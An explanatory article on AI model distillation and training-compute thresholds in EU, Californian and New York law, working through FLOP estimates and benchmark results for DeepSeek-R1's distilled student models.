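# Distilled small models and training compute as a measure of capability

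## Training compute, legal thresholds and distillation

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have used it to identify AI models that need closer scrutiny, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Distillation complicates this use of training compute because some of what a student can do comes from the operations used to train its teacher.

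### Teachers, students and base models

Most of the models in question are large language models, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and write by predicting the next token. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. It can have from under a billion to more than a trillion of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model works through varied text, often trillions of tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. The second stage, post-training, covers everything after that: fine-tuning on chosen examples, practice at following instructions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Post-training has traditionally needed far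 less compute than pretraining, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI.

To make a student, a developer often takes a pretrained model, called the base model, and trains it further on material from the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers many prompts, often writing out its step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before each answer. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also use its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token, which determine the tokens' probabilities. The student then learns from the probability of every alternative as well as from the token the teacher picked, so it learns more from each token. Some developers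 use the teacher earlier, during pretraining. Others have the student write the text and the teacher score each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

### Estimating training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds* compares training compute to the distance a car travels. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

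For most language models a developer can get a good estimate from two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so its active parameters may be a small fraction of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute and adds 4. A model that is only writing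 text skips the backward step, so it uses about 2N FLOP per token.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the EU's AI law, contain several worked examples. One is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

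Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It has six times as many parameters as the previous model but took a little over half the compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a 1-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time, assuming the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. It accepts either method, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

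The formula can also give the number of tokens that a model of a given size would need to reach a given amount of compute. An 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need ten times as many. These are the main legal thresholds in Europe and the United States, respectively, so small models will almost always stay below them because of their size, however good they are.

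There is less agreement on what to include in the total than on the formula. *The role of compute thresholds* notes that no agreed standard exists and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run.

### Why regulators chose compute

The scientific case rests on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and the size of its errors when it predicts text it has not seen before. As developers add compute, along with parameters and data, those errors shrink smoothly and fairly predictably. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then, at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps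 to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong. On either view, compute gives a rough idea of a model's general level and a much poorer one of any particular skill.

The rest of the case for compute thresholds is administrative. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), pointed out that compute is quantifiable, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. A company has to reserve its chips before a large run begins, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will take long before anyone can test the model. EU law makes use of this by requiring a provider that expects to cross the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, even if training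 has not finished.

The alternative would be to regulate by capability. The European Commission considered this for its broadest category of models but concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of the abilities and tasks that would qualify. It also wanted a condition that the many companies concerned could easily check themselves. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, so the rules don't need a separate limit for each.

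A high threshold also excludes small companies and university groups, because training runs of that size cost millions of dollars. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that as of April 2025, only about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both are 90% intervals), so thresholds fixed at these levels would cover many more models.

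Defenders of thresholds claim only that compute is a proxy for capability, meaning that it is easy to measure and stands in for what a model can do. Nobody in this literature treats it as a measurement of danger. *The role of compute thresholds* describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Crossing it should lead to reports and to evaluations that show whether the model is dangerous. The article also calls for a mechanism for updating the number, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. It cites research which found that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and has kept the option of changing its approach.

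### The thresholds in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The main thresholds now are European and Californian, and New York's is about to take effect.

**The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk.** Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI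 Act* (2025) timeline. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's recital 111, compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total. The Commission's guidelines mention distillation by name and exclude the compute that trained the teacher from the student's total.

The Act requires the Commission to amend this threshold when technological progress makes it necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

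The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to identify the wider class of general-purpose models, whose providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure as typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and it allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is excluded even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can be included below the threshold. For this purpose, the Commission counts only compute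 that directly updates the model's own parameters, which excludes the generation of synthetic data, and it has no separate provision for distillation.

**The EU's one-third rule for modified models.** The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The passage on modification does not mention distillation or synthetic data.

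The Commission made the limit relative because a given amount of fine-tuning takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. When a company fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, N in the formula C ≈ 6ND is the same for both runs and cancels out, so the company becomes a provider once it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, the limit is 12 trillion. A distillation run on a few billion tokens of teacher output falls short of that by a factor of thousands. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify for now and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed figure for a similar purpose, treating a covered model as a distinct one after more than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

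California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data.

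New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies a threshold of 10^26 operations from 1 January 2027. It is the only American statute covered here that dealt with distillation directly, but it no longer does. The original version, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also applied to any model that a developer had distilled from one of these, regardless of the compute used to train the smaller model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the original version's definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

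The governor had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and in early 2026 she signed a revision that aligned it with California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped the dollar figure and the clause on distillation but kept the 10^26 threshold. The act now uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, which requires annual revenue above $500 million. Its new definition of a frontier model, like California's, mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 New York's threshold has been enacted but is not yet in force.

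### Models below the line

When a compute threshold is used as a filter, false alarms are easier to correct than misses. If a model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless, the examination that follows can clear it, and EU law allows a provider to argue this when it notifies the Commission. Misses are harder to correct because crossing the threshold is what prompts the examination. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's legislators left models below their threshold out of SB 53 altogether, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and rely on an annual report to recommend changes of scope. The California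 Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a warning that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

A highly capable student model trained with little compute would be a miss of this kind. If such models can exist, what can anyone learn about a student's abilities from its own training compute?

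## What counts as a student's own compute

A student's "own" compute can mean any of three amounts, and for a single model the largest may be thousands of times the smallest. Distillation-run compute covers only the training run on the teacher's outputs. Student-only compute adds the pretraining of the base model, so it covers all the training that shaped the student's parameters. Teacher-inclusive compute also includes training the teacher and generating its outputs. The smallest figure makes a distilled model look most impressive, and writers often quote one of the three without saying which.

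### One student, three totals

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller students. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to work out all three totals for one of these students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 samples.

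Roughly 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces. To make them, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each prompt several times, and it kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 cover tasks such as writing and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of them from the training data of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. The traces are long. A maths sample averages about 6,100 tokens and a coding sample about 7,400, while a general one averages 1,400. The average over all 804,745 samples is 5,355 tokens, which gives the size of the dataset:

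804,745 × 5,355 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 tokens

DeepSeek trained its students on this dataset for two to three epochs, meaning two to three complete passes. The formula C ≈ 6ND then gives the distillation-run compute:

Two epochs: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Three epochs: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (12.9 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

For the student-only count, the base model has to go in. Alibaba's Qwen team reports in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that it pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens:

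6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 1,400 to 2,100 times the compute of the distillation run. Adding the run raises the total by less than 0.1%, so student-only compute is also about 3.5 × 10^24.

The teacher has a base model of its own. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens:

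6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports only chip time for the later stages. Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 119,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek spent teaching V3 to handle longer texts come to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That total includes 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor whose answers DeepSeek used to start R1's training, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The conversion is rough because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which loads the chips differently from pretraining. But even at five times the rate, the 147,000 GPU-hours would come to less than 10^24 FLOP.

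Everything together comes to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, whose compute DeepSeek does not report.

| Count for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | FLOP | Compared with 10^23 | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation-run | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 40 to 60 times below | about 0.02% |
| Student-only | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35 times above | 35% |
| Teacher-inclusive | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71 times above | 71% |

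So this student stays below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP even when all of its teacher's training compute is counted. It is therefore a poor example of a model that falls below the threshold because the law ignores the teacher. DeepSeek found that its students reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, but their teacher also took little compute to train relative to the threshold.

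The total for the largest of the six students is closer to the threshold. DeepSeek made this student from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's training at 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 3.6 × 10^24 for V3-Base and R1 gives 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The excess is far smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates in such estimates, so we can't be confident which side the total falls on. The student-only figure is safely below the threshold.

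### The European rules under each count

The distillation run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used far less than the 10^23 FLOP that the EU associates with a general-purpose model. Including the base model's compute brings the total to 35 times that threshold, so also counting the teacher's compute doesn't change whether the model meets it.

Which of these figures applies depends partly on who did the training. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's traces, the compute for that run would have been added to the model's existing 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because DeepSeek, a different company, did the fine-tuning, the one-third rule for modified models applies.

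A third of Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining compute is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The distillation run used 460 to 700 times less than that, and it would also fall below the fallback cutoff of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On this reading, DeepSeek does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model, and Alibaba remains responsible only for the original. If DeepSeek had crossed the cutoff, its duties would still have covered only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

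Student-only compute doesn't work for the one-third test. It includes the original model's compute, so it would always exceed a third of that compute, and even a company that fine-tuned a model on a single page of text would become a provider. Including the teacher's compute does make a difference, because counting V3-Base and R1 along with the distillation run would bring the modification to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cutoff. Nearly all of that is V3's pretraining. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours amount to only about 5% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-32B. But the Commission's count for models without systemic risk excludes the teacher's compute, since training a teacher updates only the teacher's parameters.

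For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher, so its total falls between student-only and teacher-inclusive compute. It also counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from. Public synthetic data is exempt. For other synthetic data, the developer must include the samples it discarded, so if it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

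DeepSeek's figures illustrate how much compute discarded samples can add. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create the data, which would be 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP at V3's pretraining rate, or about 19 times as much. Much of the gap presumably comes from rejected answers and from the inefficiency of generating text one token at a time. Creating the dataset therefore probably took more compute than training the 32-billion-parameter student on it. Both amounts are negligible next to the 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the base model.

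Casper and colleagues draw almost the opposite boundary. They want developers to count the compute used to train a teacher, because the student's capabilities depend on it, but to leave out the compute used to train open models obtained free from others. They exempt open models for practical reasons: the training records are often incomplete, and anyone can already get the capabilities of a model that is free to download. Under their principles, DeepSeek would leave out Alibaba's 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and count its own 3.6 × 10^24. The two totals are nearly equal by coincidence.

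The count could be very different for another company. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so a startup could download both the teacher and the base model, generate its own traces and train a student. Both exemptions would then apply, and the startup would count perhaps 10^22 FLOP for a model with the same history. Casper and colleagues anticipate that a developer might abuse this by publishing its own base model or teacher just to avoid counting the compute used to train it. They suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months.

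They also use DeepSeek-V3 as their example of a misleadingly low figure. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, but it had improved V3 in post-training with reasoning traces from an R1-series model whose cost it had not published. DeepSeek's later figures suggest that the omission was small. Training R1 from V3-Base took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, and that total already included V3-Base's pretraining. The comparison is rough, because the teacher may have been an earlier R1 model that took a different amount of compute. Counting the teacher's compute still matters more for a student whose teacher came out of a much larger pretraining run.

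### A 2,000-fold saving

Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, conclude that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model is "over 2,000 times more compute-efficient" than training its ordinary counterpart. The counterpart is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. With 36 trillion training tokens, it took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen3-8B with a later version of R1 as the teacher. Wani and colleagues assume a dataset of 600 million tokens and add up two costs:

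Teacher writing the data: 2 × (685 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^6) ≈ 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Student training on it: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (600 × 10^6) ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP

The sum is 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and dividing 1.7 × 10^24 by it gives roughly 2,000.

The ratio compares the compute for the distillation run, including the teacher's text generation, with that for a full pretraining run. But the student starts out as Qwen3-8B, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and the comparison counts that pretraining only for the other model. If both totals include it, the distilled model has taken about 0.05% more compute than its counterpart, rather than less.

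The inputs are also wrong, but the errors work in opposite directions, so they matter less than one might expect. Wani and colleagues explain that DeepSeek had reported samples and not tokens, so they assumed an average of 750 tokens per sample. The average in *DeepSeek-R1* is 5,355, seven times as high. They also assumed one epoch where DeepSeek used two or three. Both assumptions understate the compute that distillation used. However, they also counted all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters when only 37 billion are active for any token, which overstates the compute needed to generate each token 18-fold.

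Correcting the token count alone would cut the ratio from 2,000 to about 280. Correcting everything except the missing base model brings it back to between 1,800 and 2,400, because the mistakes happen to cancel. What does change is where the compute goes. In the original calculation the teacher's writing makes up 97% of the bill, but with the corrected inputs the student's training is more than half. (All of this assumes, as Wani and colleagues do, that DeepSeek reused the original 800,000 samples. This student came later and is not among the six that DeepSeek lists for that dataset.)

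The ratio of 2,000 is a fair answer for a company that can download a good base model for free and wants to know how much cheaper it is to distill into that model than to pretrain a new one. The compute already spent on the base model doesn't affect the company's budget. But fine-tuning in general takes far less compute than pretraining. One of the paper's own examples, a conventional fine-tuning run on 10 billion tokens for three epochs, takes 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1,200 times less than pretraining Qwen3-8B. So a ratio in the thousands mostly reflects how small fine-tuning runs are, whether or not a teacher wrote the data. It gives no reason to think that anyone can build a capable 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with 10^21 FLOP.

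### Total and active parameters

The same paper contains a different kind of error, and this one moves a model across a legal line. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a mixture-of-experts model whose name records its 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Wani and colleagues list its training compute as 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the result of putting the total into the formula:

Total parameters: 6 × (235 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

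Active parameters: 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The first figure is five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the second is less than half of it. The active parameter count is the right one to use, because inactive parameters take up memory but add almost no FLOP.

The same table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate from its active parameters. So the table makes it look as if the Qwen model used 15 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, when the real ratio is about 1.4.

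Wani and colleagues report that the distilled 8-billion-parameter student scored 86% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 85.7% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which they say needed nearly 60,000 times more training compute. If we count only the large model's active parameters and include the base model's pretraining in the student's total, the large model took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the student 1.7 × 10^24, a difference of less than three times.

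The mistake is easy to make because the version of the formula in the European Commission's guidelines multiplies by the total number of parameters, and a reader can miss that it applies only to dense models. For other models, the Commission gives a more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass.

The chip time used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 supports counting only the parameters active on each token. If all 671 billion parameters had worked on every token, pretraining would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the teacher-inclusive total for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would be about six times the European threshold instead of below it. But finishing that much computation in 2.664 million GPU-hours would have required about 6 × 10^15 operations per second from each chip. That is six times the peak speed the Commission uses for the H100,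 which is closely related to the H800s DeepSeek used, and lower-precision arithmetic could only about double that peak. Counting only active parameters gives roughly 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, which is a plausible rate for these chips.

### Base models that are already students

Qwen2.5-32B had already trained on other models' output before DeepSeek fine-tuned it, which the calculations so far ignore. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* names Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as the sources of synthetic text in its pretraining data, mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Separate reward models filtered this text. Qwen2 models also scored the rest of the training text for quality and sorted it by subject, so they influenced the selection of text they did not write. The report does not give the share of the 18 trillion tokens that was synthetic.

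Without knowing what share of the training tokens came from the Qwen2 models, nobody outside Alibaba can separate distillation from the rest of the student's training. Suppose, for illustration, that one trillion tokens came from those models. Training on them would have taken 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough on its own to cross the 10^23 line. The figure of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP would still be correct for DeepSeek's distillation run, but it would cover only about 1% of the compute used to train the student on other models' outputs.

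The teacher-inclusive total has the opposite problem, since it grows with every generation of teachers included. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or more if the Qwen team discarded much of the output. Training that model took far more. Alibaba trained the Qwen2 models on 7 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-billion-parameter version. Adding this to the 7.1 × 10^24 already counted brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The student's total is therefore well below the systemic-risk threshold with one generation of teachers included, but about level with it when a second is added. The Qwen2 models may also have had teachers, which would raise the total further.

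Student-only compute stays at 3.5 × 10^24 throughout. It is the easiest of the three to calculate from published figures, but it is the same for any two base models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, even if one learned entirely from human writing and the other largely from a stronger model.

A developer can train a student on a teacher's outputs without intending to. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It also found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that V3-Base may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. The European Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of the compute count for a similar reason, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from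 other public text.

DeepSeek does not identify the OpenAI models or estimate how much of their output it collected. Wani and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. If V3-Base's total included the training compute of a teacher that size, the total for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would be more than six times as large. The increase would come entirely from counting a model whose answers DeepSeek's web crawler happened to collect, but leaving that compute out treats V3-Base as if it had no teacher.

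## Students trained on a teacher's written reasoning

DeepSeek's web crawler picked up OpenAI's answers by accident, but developers who want a capable student collect a teacher's answers deliberately, using prompts chosen for the skills they want the student to learn. Small models trained this way have come close to much larger ones on mathematics and programming tests, and the fine-tuning adds almost nothing to their training compute.

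### From the teacher's text to the student's loss

The best prompts for collecting traces are problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or programming tasks with test cases. The teacher attempts each problem several times, and the developer keeps the correct attempts. The attempts differ because a setting called temperature makes the teacher's choice of tokens partly random. For the dataset described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek checked answers by rule where it could, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the rest with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

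This filtering can make the training data more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher solves a problem in one of four attempts, the student trains only on the successful one.

The last step is fine-tuning. At each position in a trace, the student receives the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far, and it gives a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure minimises this loss:

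L = −Σ log p_S(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, p_S is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the trace. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the student gave it 1%. Training therefore pushes the student to change most where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write.

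The teacher's own probabilities do not appear in the loss. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, show why the method still counts as distillation. Ideally, the student would give every possible response y the same probability as the teacher does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it is from doing so:

D = Σ p_T(y|x) [log p_T(y|x) − log p_S(y|x)]

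This sum runs over all possible responses, and p_T is the teacher's probability. The first term inside the brackets depends only on the teacher, so training the student can't change it, and we can drop it. This leaves the average of −log p_S(y|x) over the teacher's responses. There are too many possible responses to add up, but a developer can estimate the average by sampling responses from the teacher. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so −log p_S(y|x) becomes the loss above.

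The developer therefore needs only the teacher's text and the student's weights. The two models can divide text into tokens differently, because the student's software re-splits the teacher's text into its own tokens. Matching logits is much harder in that case, since the two models score different sets of tokens.

Closed models can therefore serve as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning traces from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the traces, depending on the teacher. The traces had a much smaller advantage over answers alone on MATH, a harder test, where the student scored 12–16% with traces and 11% with answers.

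One weakness of the method is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote but later has to continue its own. A small early mistake can lead it into a situation that no training example covered. Yan and colleagues asked a fine-tuned student to answer 50,000 of its own training questions again, stopping each answer when it reached one and a half times the length of the teacher's. The student reached that limit on 15,000 questions. They then cut these answers off at a random point in the second half and had the teacher finish them, which gave the student examples of how to recover. This remedy helped little in a smaller trial. Training on 7,700 such examples raised the student's score on one mathematics contest from 74.2% to 74.8% and left its score on another unchanged.

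### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek's six students, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are the best-known case of output distillation. DeepSeek trained them using only fine-tuning. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially, but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

The tests cover mathematics, science and programming. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem American mathematics contest for strong school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the Codeforces rating places a model on the scale used for human competitors on a programming site. Every other score is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

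| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
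| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model when DeepSeek did this work, scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within seven points of that, and even the smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o.

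The smallest student led only in mathematics and on Codeforces, however, and was far behind GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered without long reasoning. On a set of contest problems from 2024, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per answer on average and R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning. A student that has learned to write at R1's length uses much more compute per answer than its size suggests. But giving GPT-4o more attempts did not close the gap. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and took the most common one, GPT-4o rose only to 13.4%, while the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5% to 83.3% and the 70-billion-parameter student reached 86.7%, equal to R1's own result by majority vote.

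All six students trained on the same 800,000 samples, so differences between them come mostly from their base models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student are level on AIME, although the Llama base took more than four times as much compute to pretrain. The larger model is six points ahead on GPQA Diamond. (A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small gaps in that column mean little.)

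The gains hold up on contests that took place after DeepSeek released the students. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 46.5% on AIME 2024, 37.9% on AIME 2025 and 43.1% on AIME 2026. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 1.9%, 0.8% and 0.2%. The two models differ by less than 0.1% in student-only compute. Some of the gap in scores arises because a base model that has never learned to answer questions often produces a badly formatted answer or none at all. The gap also raises the question of how much the base model could already do.

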